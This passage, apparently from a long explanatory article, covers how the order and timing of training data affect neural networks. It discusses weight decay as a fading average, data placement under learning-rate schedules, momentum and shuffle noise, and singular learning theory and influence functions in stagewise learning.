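The loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, so a network can lose some effects of earlier training almost immediately and keep others for thousands of steps, even without barriers in the loss landscape. This can happen within a single bowl. The effects would all fade at the same rate only if the bowl had the same curvature in every direction.

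### Training in backward order

Dherin and colleagues also tested training in which the same batches always come last. In their backward procedure, the network returns to its initial parameters at every step and trains again on all the batches received so far, from newest to oldest. After three batches, the order of updates is 3, 2, 1 instead of the ordinary 1, 2, 3. After a fourth, it is 4, 3, 2, 1, so the effect of the newest data always has the most time to fade.

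They proved that, if every update brings any two parameter settings closer together by at least a fixed factor, the backward sequence settles at a single point. The ordinary sequence generally does not settle under a constant learning rate, because each new batch pushes it somewhere else. For example, suppose one kind of batch always sends the network to point P and another kind always sends it to Q, wherever it was before. In the ordinary order, the network keeps jumping between P and Q, whereas in the backward order it stays wherever the first batch sends it.

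Real networks showed a milder form of the same behaviour. The loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with batches of eight images and a constant learning rate, fell faster and fluctuated less in the backward order. Several other networks showed the same pattern. In another experiment, the researchers restarted the backward procedure halfway through, from the parameters it had reached. The network settled again, but at a different test accuracy, while ordinary training moved back and forth between the two levels.

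This is direct evidence that, when the learning rate stays constant, the last few updates largely determine a network's weights at any moment. The backward procedure is not a practical way to train, because it needs about two million updates for 2,000 steps and in theory its end points are no better on average than those of ordinary training. Lowering the learning rate also makes a network settle, with almost no extra computation, but it changes which data have the most influence.

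### Parameters as a fading average

Language models usually train with AdamW. At each step, this optimiser computes a running average of recent gradients, rescales it separately for each parameter, and moves the parameters accordingly. It also shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay. If w is the strength of the weight decay, the rule is

new parameters = (1 − r w) × old parameters − r × rescaled average gradient

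This has the same form as the one-parameter example, in which each step kept nine tenths of the old value and added something new. The parameters are therefore a fading average of all past updates. Bergsma and colleagues extended this idea, which they credit to Wang and Aitchison, to learning rates that change during training. If training has T steps and the learning rate at step i is rᵢ, the weight of that step's update in the finished model is

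rᵢ w × (1 − rᵢ₊₁ w) × (1 − rᵢ₊₂ w) × … × (1 − r_T w)

The brackets give more weight to late steps, because less shrinking follows them. But the factor rᵢ gives more weight to steps with a high learning rate, which usually come earlier. The update with the most weight can therefore come well before the end of training.

Let τ = 1/(r w T), which is roughly the fraction of the run over which the average fades. If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak r to zero, with no warm-up and τ below 1, an update's weight is greatest when a fraction √τ of training remains. With τ = 0.1, this is 68% of the way through. An update with 1% of training left then has only about 5% of the greatest weight, close to the 4% or so for an update at the very start.

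### Where to place good data

To test this, Bergsma and colleagues used training re-evaluation curves, their name for a finished model's losses on its own training batches. A low point on a curve marks data that the model retained well. They measured 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter.

The shape of the curve depended mainly on τ. Changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect on the shape if they changed τ by the same amount. When τ and the number of tokens per parameter matched, the shapes for models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters agreed closely, although the larger model used a thousand times as much computation. Switching off momentum (the running average of gradients) hardly altered the curve, so weight decay evidently matters much more here.

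The curves also predicted where in training good data would help most. The researchers trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a mixture rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, placing the code-rich data in a different tenth of the run each time. Under all three schedules, the loss on new code was lowest when this data had come at the low point of the re-evaluation curve.

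For the schedule with a sharp drop in the learning rate, the best place for good data was therefore before the drop. The ordinary training loss kept falling after the drop, which could easily have suggested placing the good data there. With a linear decay to zero, the low point came late, but slightly before the final steps.

The weights in the fading average do not fully explain the curves. An early update followed a slope that no longer applies once the network has moved on, so early data have less effect than their weight suggests. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this with a second factor:

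predicted curve = 1 − √(weight of the update) × (share of training completed)ᵐ

They used their smallest models to estimate how the exponent m varies. The predicted curve shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones, even for models with 3.3 billion parameters. The formula predicts only the shape of the curve and not its depth, so it can show when a model retains data best but not how large the advantage is. A low curve also does not guarantee a good model, since the level of the curve was a weak guide to performance across different training settings.

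The theory offers a plausible explanation for a puzzling result with Llama 3. Its developers added the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a great deal on similar questions, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, which is only about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The questions could therefore hardly have changed the model. However, the larger model may also have had less to learn from them, so the result does not test the theory.

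The researchers ran their own test on a 3.9-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens. They continued training for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics. At all three learning rates tested, loss on mathematical text was lower when these tokens came halfway through the additional training than when they came at the end. The differences were small, as expected when the inserted text is only 0.14% of all the training data.

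### Momentum and the noise from shuffling

Momentum, a running average of gradients, is a second, much shorter memory. In the simplest form, each step replaces the average m with β m + (1 − β) g, where g is the new gradient, and then moves the parameters by −r m, where r is the learning rate. This spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps. With β = 0.9, a tenth of it reaches the parameters immediately and the rest follows over the next few dozen steps.

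If training stops after K steps, the gradient from step i has taken effect with a weight of

1 − β^(K − i + 1)

Over 16 steps, this weight falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. The last few gradients are still partly in the running average when training ends, so momentum works slightly against recency.

These unequal weights also change how the effect of order depends on the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, all gradients count equally to first order, so reordering them matters only through the bracket, at order r². With momentum, moving a gradient to another position changes its weight, which makes a difference at order r. In Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, a replay experiment from June 2026 tests this prediction:

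1. Train a Pythia model with one billion parameters for a while, so that the optimiser's running averages fill up.
2. Save the parameters and the running averages.
3. From this saved state, train on the same examples in many different orders, with the computer set to repeat every calculation exactly.
4. Measure the variance of the results across orders.
5. Return to the saved state, change the learning rate and repeat.

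The logarithm of the variance rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the learning rate r, and the slope is the power of r to which the variance is proportional. Since variance is a squared quantity, an effect of order r² should give a slope of 4 and an effect of order r a slope of 2. The measured slopes were 4.00 for plain gradient descent, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate would thus reduce the variance by a factor of 16 with plain gradient descent, but only 4 with momentum and about 3.6 with AdamW. In a related experiment, when the running average faded at a rate proportional to the learning rate, the slope returned to nearly 4.

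The bracket is no longer the leading term with AdamW, which probably explains why it works so poorly there. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, the bracket formula picked the better order 81.5% of the time after 20 steps of plain gradient descent on each data set, but only 57.1% of the time with AdamW.

A slope describes how the effect changes with the learning rate but not its size, which is modest. Sweeney fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the average losses of the two mixtures differed by 0.0008, and the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0017. A comparison based on one shuffle of each would have favoured the wrong mixture 33% of the time. This matters when choosing between two similar mixtures, but such small differences in loss are unlikely to change a model's behaviour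 substantially.

This noise could build up over a long run. Sweeney calculates that if we divide training into N short windows, the effect of order grows in proportion to √N when each window is freshly shuffled, and can grow in proportion to N when all windows have the same internal order. For simple momentum, the linear estimate is probably too pessimistic, because whatever remains in the running average at the end of one window reaches the parameters in the next.

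### Estimating other orders without retraining

If order effects really come from individual steps, it should be possible to calculate the result of a new order from one completed run. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, developed a method for this. They train a model once and save its parameters at every step. At each saved point, they calculate the update that each of the batches would have produced there, and how that update would change if the parameters were slightly different. For a new order, they then add up the estimated updates one by one:

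next estimate = current estimate − r × (stored update + correction for the distance from the saved point)

The stored quantities are huge, so the method compresses them with random projections. It needs about T² gradient calculations for T batches, or about 100 for ten batches, whereas retraining in every possible order would take 3.6 million training runs. The researchers report that the method reproduces the performance of models trained in the new orders. They use it to search for good orders and to estimate how a batch's position affects how well the model memorises that batch.

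The correction is reliable only while the new path stays close to the saved one. That is a reasonable assumption for fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but doubtful at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at that stage was enough to move a small image classifier into another basin. Early order effects still arise from individual steps, but we can't calculate them from the slope and curvature along a single path.

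### Whether order carries its own signal

In the accounts so far, order determines how much weight each piece of data has. LeDoux makes the stronger claim that the order itself carries information that a network can learn from. The proposed mechanism is the term −r HB gA from the two-step derivation, which is the change that training on A makes to B's gradient. Under random shuffling, these terms point in varying directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If every pass uses the same order, they can point the same way each time and add up without cancelling.

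The best evidence comes from the frequencies the networks used. A network can solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves, and many frequencies will work. One of LeDoux's fixed orders sorted the examples by the remainder when their first number is divided by 99. The dominant frequency in the trained network was then 101, which is the task's modulus (9,973) divided by 99 and rounded. It was the same for all six random seeds, even though each seed also selected different training examples. No single example encodes the divisor 99, so the order must have determined which solution the network found.

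LeDoux also reports that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient. LeDoux saved the network before a pass through the data, ran three reshuffled passes from that point and averaged their gradients. The ordering component was the part of the actual pass's gradient that did not point along this average. This figure is much weaker evidence, because the share was 87% for the network whose data was reshuffled on every pass, which learned almost nothing general, and 83% and 84% for the two networks that succeeded. A network can evidently have a large ordering component without learning anything from the order, and LeDoux does distinguish the component from the useful signal within it. Sweeney similarly notes that a component can make up a large share of the gradient at each step without making a large difference at the end.

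The benefit also shrank when the data were less scarce. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all possible examples, fixed orders were only about 20% faster than reshuffling in a single-seed comparison. The order that sorted examples by their answers prevented learning. So a repeated order can help or hurt by selecting one solution among many, which is a form of path dependence. The effect has little to do with recency because it comes from the whole repeated sequence.

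### How much recency this explains

For pre-training on shuffled data, the single-step accounts seem to explain most of the pattern. The fading average and the learning-rate schedule predict which part of training a model retains best, across a wide range of model sizes, without assuming anything about basins or barriers. They also support Lesci and colleagues' suspicion that the learning rate caused the recency effect in the Pythia models. The predictions cover only the shape of the effect, so its size is still unexplained.

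Weight decay is far too slow to explain quick changes during fine-tuning. In the experiments with pirate slang, an earlier behaviour disappeared in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. Even with a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1, 32 steps would shrink the old parameters by only about 0.1%, so the new gradients must have removed the behaviour. The formula for fading near a minimum allows this, since removing 90% of an effect in 32 steps requires r h to be about 0.07, and plain gradient descent remains stable up to 2. However, the pirate experiments did not measure the curvature, so this shows only that such a quick change is possible within one bowl.

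If the curvature is constant, the formula also cannot explain why the speed of that change depended so strongly on the learning rate. The curvature probably changed during fine-tuning, or the larger steps led the model to generalise differently. Either way, the slope and curvature at the start would not have been enough to predict the result.

In directions where the data curve the loss, the influence of earlier training fades at a rate that depends on the curvature. Where the curvature is zero, r h is also zero, so the formula predicts no fading and only weight decay would remove the influence. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, halving the influence this way takes about 23,000 steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs.

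## Degenerate minima and learning in stages

The influence of early data can persist in directions where the loss has no curvature, but zero curvature does not always mean the loss is flat. The loss x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum but still rises as x moves away, whereas a loss that does not depend on x stays constant. The Hessian at the minimum is the same in both cases, but singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, distinguishes between them. It also offers an explanation of why learning happens in stages, and the effect of an example may depend on the stage a network has reached.

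### How much nearby volume has low loss

Choose a small tolerance ε and consider all the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above the lowest value. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (Some minima add a logarithmic factor.) For the loss x², the settings within the tolerance form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. For x⁴, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second 0.2. A lower λ therefore means that more of the neighbourhood has low loss and the minimum is more degenerate. In an ordinary bowl with d parameters, λ is d/2.

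Minima in the same connected region of low loss can have different local learning coefficients (λ). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the loss a²b⁴, which is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The lines cross at the origin, so no barrier separates any of these points. Away from the origin, the loss rises as a² on either side of the first line and as b⁴ on either side of the second, so λ is ½ on the first line and ¼ on the second.

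Lau and colleagues also developed a way to estimate λ for a real network by randomly disturbing its parameters and measuring the average rise in loss. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all led to lower estimates of λ.

### Jumps between regions

For a Bayesian learner, the total probability of a region of parameter settings after n examples depends mainly on its free energy,

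free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

where the loss is the lowest average loss in the region. Lower free energy means higher probability, and a difference of 3 makes one region about 20 times as probable as another. With few examples, a degenerate region can win despite a higher loss. As n grows, the first term outweighs the second.

Suppose region P has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while region Q has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 10. According to the formula, P is about 24 times as probable as Q after 1,700 examples, but Q is more than 40 times as probable as P after 2,100. The learner jumps from one region to the other within a few hundred examples, even though all the data come from the same source.

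If two regions have equal losses, the one with the lower λ is more probable. After 10,000 examples, a region whose λ is lower by 1 is 10,000 times as probable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this comparison to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a tiny network that has to store six features in two dimensions. Many of its solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The formula predicts a jump from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

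Under gradient descent, the same network paused at some of the same solutions, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. But the jump from pentagon to hexagon did not appear. Chen and colleagues note that Bayesian and gradient descent transitions need not match, because probability can shift between distant regions while gradient descent has to travel between them. They still conjecture that the transitions seen in gradient descent have Bayesian counterparts.

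In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues divided the training of a small language model, with about 3 million parameters, into stages at the plateaus in the estimated λ. Most of these stages coincided with changes in what the model could do, starting with predicting common pairs of tokens and ending with induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They describe this as preliminary evidence that degeneracy and development are linked.

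### The classical influence function

To connect these stages with training data, we need a measure of how much one example affects the loss on another. The classical influence function estimates what would happen if training gave example i slightly more weight:

influence of i on j = − (gradient of j's loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of i's loss)

Here H is the Hessian of the total training loss at the minimum that training reached. Extra weight on i pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers i's loss, and the curvature of the total loss limits how far they move. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this curvature and gives the resulting change in the parameters. A negative influence means that extra weight on i lowers the loss on j.

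In the one-parameter example, the combined loss of A and B has a curvature of 2 and its minimum at x = 0. A's gradient there is −1 and B's is 1, so the influence of A on B is +½. The calculation does not use the order of training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two copies of an example always get the same score, wherever they occurred in training.

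The formula fails when H has no inverse. In the two-weight model, training on A alone leaves no curvature along the second weight. If we then add a little of example B, which pushes in that direction, the formula has to divide by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature. The predicted movement along the second weight is then inversely proportional to that constant, so it is ten times as large with a damping of 0.01 as with 0.1.

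### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function does not need the inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single minimum with a probability distribution over parameter settings, and ask how the average loss on j changes when i gets more weight. The answer is

influence of i on j = − covariance of (loss on i, loss on j)

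If the settings that do well on i also tend to do well on j, the covariance is positive and extra weight on i helps with j. With a flat prior, the result for A and B in the one-parameter example is +0.375 instead of +0.5. The relative difference shrinks as we add more copies of both examples, because the distribution narrows around the minimum. Kreer and colleagues show that the two measures agree in this limit for models without degeneracy.

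Researchers estimate the covariance in a real network by taking gradient steps with added noise, using a penalty to keep the parameters near their trained values, and recording the losses as they go. The estimates predict the effects of retraining about as well as the best classical approximations, but the sampling can be biased. The definition of the covariance also includes the noise level and the strength of the penalty, and there is no rigorous way to choose them yet.

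Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, combined this measure with the jumps between regions, which they call phases. Suppose a Bayesian learner is in phase U with probability p and in phase V with probability 1 − p. The covariance is then the sum of two parts:

- within phases: p × (covariance in U) + (1 − p) × (covariance in V)
- between phases: p(1 − p) × (change in average loss on i) × (change in average loss on j)

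The changes are the differences in average loss between V and U. The between-phase part disappears when the learner is firmly in one phase and is largest when p is ½.

For instance, suppose the covariance is 0.02 within each phase, so that i slightly helps with j, and the move from U to V lowers the average loss on i by 0.6 and raises it on j by 0.4. Halfway through, the between-phase part is ¼ × (−0.6) × 0.4 = −0.06, so the total covariance is −0.04. The influence goes from −0.02 to +0.04 and back to −0.02, so i is harmful only during the transition. If the covariances within the two phases had opposite signs, the influence would change sign permanently.

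This prediction is fairly weak. Influence can peak or change sign at a transition but need not, and we would need to know both phases to say which pairs of examples the transition affects.

### When "dog" helps and harms "sparrow"

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on eight living things with features arranged in a hierarchy. The first division separates animals from plants, the next separates mammals from birds, and the last separates individual items such as dog and cat. A linear network with two layers of weights had to produce each item's features, and it learned the broad distinctions first.

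Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the mathematics behind this sequence. Let s be the strength of a distinction in the data and a the amount of it that the network has learned. In suitable units of time,

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and it stops when a reaches s. If a starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a distinction of strength 2 by time 1.9, and one of strength 1 by about time 3.5. If the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

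Extra weight on dog improved the network's output for sparrow early in training and worsened it later. A simplified case with two features shows how this can happen. Let the correct output be (2, 1) for dog and (2, −1) for sparrow, where the first number represents a feature all animals share and the second separates mammals from birds. At first, extra weight on dog speeds up learning of the shared feature. When the network has learned only that feature, its output is (2, 0) for both animals. More weight on dog now raises the second number for both, which moves it further from the correct value of −1 for sparrow. Once the network can tell the two apart, extra weight on dog no longer affects sparrow. In the experiment, the harm peaked while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds.

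When the researchers retrained the network without dog, the losses on other items changed over time in much the same way as the influence estimates. They also left dog out for only 100 passes through the data at a time, at different points in training. As the estimates had predicted, removing it around pass 6,000 lowered the loss on cat the most, and removing it around pass 3,000 raised that loss the most. The critical point for sparrow came earlier.

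These short removals are good evidence that timing matters during training, but the researchers measured the loss only while each removal lasted, not at the end of training. The network was large enough to fit all eight items exactly, so the effect would probably disappear with enough further training on the full data. Every training step used all the available data, so there was no batch order to change. The reported agreement with retraining is somewhat inflated, because the main comparison uses the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results.

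Lee and colleagues also derived the influence curves from the equations for gradient descent, without using a posterior. The results are therefore consistent with singular learning theory but do not depend on it.

### Brackets and repeated patterns

The same study measured influence between types of token in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets (and similar paired marks) helped each other. The influence soon changed sign as the model learned to distinguish them, much as it did for dog and sparrow. Tokens in repeated patterns helped each other more and more from about step 128 to step 30,000, and less after that. This timing matches earlier measurements of when Pythia models develop induction.

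To see the transition in more detail, the researchers trained another model of this size and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply just after the parts of the model responsible for induction began to form, so this kind of influence seems to be a sign that a transition has started, not an advance warning.

They also changed the timing of data directly, in a model with 3 million parameters trained for 15,000 steps. In each run, they quadrupled the weight of tokens in repeated patterns for a single window of 500 steps. Without this change, induction formed at around step 7,000. Windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 brought it forward, to as early as step 5,000. Windows near the beginning delayed induction or prevented it from forming stably, and a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference.

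All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the timing of the extra weight must have caused the differences. But with only one starting point, we cannot tell how typical those differences are. The harm from early emphasis is surprising, since one might expect more practice to help at any time. The last window ended about a third of the way through training, so the experiment does not test the effect of extra weight near the end of a run.

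### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The main weakness of this account is that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning, while real networks train with gradient descent. Levine lists the connection between the two kinds of learning as an open problem. Even the linear network poses a difficulty, because the usual definition of λ applies only at a minimum, and the network's plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions.

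*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. The mathematics suggests that, at very small learning rates, this noise moves a network along connected zero-loss solutions towards the more degenerate ones. With the loss a²b⁴, a network that starts on the line a = 0 would drift to the origin, with a pull that grows as it gets closer, and then stay on the more degenerate line b = 0. Larsson does not prove that training converges to this behaviour.

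Noise from random batches is not equally strong in every direction. The post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows that, in its simple models with one or two parameters, the noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature. It therefore vanishes in degenerate directions. The consequences depended on the landscape:

- When a line of zero-loss solutions had curvature across it, the batches kept knocking the parameters off the line. They zigzagged along it towards the most degenerate point, where the Bayesian posterior also concentrates.
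- When the line had no curvature in any direction, the parameters got stuck on reaching it. They stayed at a constant distance from the most degenerate point even though no barrier stood in the way.

The drift can be slow even in the first case. In Di Carlo and colleagues' formula, noise of equal strength pushes a network along the line a = 0 with a force proportional to 1/b, which grows near the origin. But if the noise is proportional to the curvature across the line, which is 2b⁴, the force is proportional to b³ and shrinks near the origin. The post reports a slowdown of this kind.

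The post also tested barriers in landscapes with one parameter. With a high enough learning rate, runs crossed the barrier from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one. Making the sharp minimum sharper helped them escape, even though it also raised the barrier. No run crossed between two degenerate minima. In these examples, a lack of curvature held the parameters in place more effectively than a high barrier did. Real networks have so many directions to move in that they may rarely get stuck completely, and the post acknowledges that its models are very remote from them.

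*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) partly connects the two kinds of learning. It argues that, after long training, gradient descent settles locally into a version of the posterior modified to account for which regions gradient descent can easily reach. The theory assumes large batches and describes where training eventually settles. It may apply less well to language models, whose training usually stops before convergence, and even less well to short fine-tuning runs.

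### Whether late data have a special role

A Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior from the same examples in any order, even if the posterior jumps between regions along the way. Singular learning theory alone therefore cannot predict a recency effect.

It does predict that a small amount of data can have a large effect near a transition. If P and Q are equally probable, adding ten examples that each have a loss 1 lower in Q than in P makes Q about 22,000 times as probable as P. But removing ten such examples from the beginning of the data would favour P by the same factor, so the learner is equally sensitive to old and new data.

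Order matters only once we replace the Bayesian learner with gradient descent, where the effect of a step depends on what the network has already learned. This could explain why extra weight on repeated patterns helped at one stage and hurt at another, and perhaps some critical learning periods. The explanation is harder to apply to fine-tuning, because the free energy formula assumes all the data come from one source. One could test whether quick changes in behaviour during fine-tuning are transitions of this kind by estimating λ every few steps and checking whether it jumps at the same time.

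Wang and colleagues measured the effect of timing more directly, without assuming any phases. They estimated how the final model would change if training had left out an example at one particular step. Their method tracks how each later step shrinks or otherwise changes the example's initial effect on the parameters, depending on the curvature, as in the fading formula for single steps. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of its usual data set, the average influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end.

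The late rise is a recency effect, and the calculation behind it uses only gradients, curvature and learning rates. The early peak fits the finding of Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive at the start of training, although a linear estimate like this one is probably least reliable then. In a separate test that supports the early peak, selecting better data only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout.
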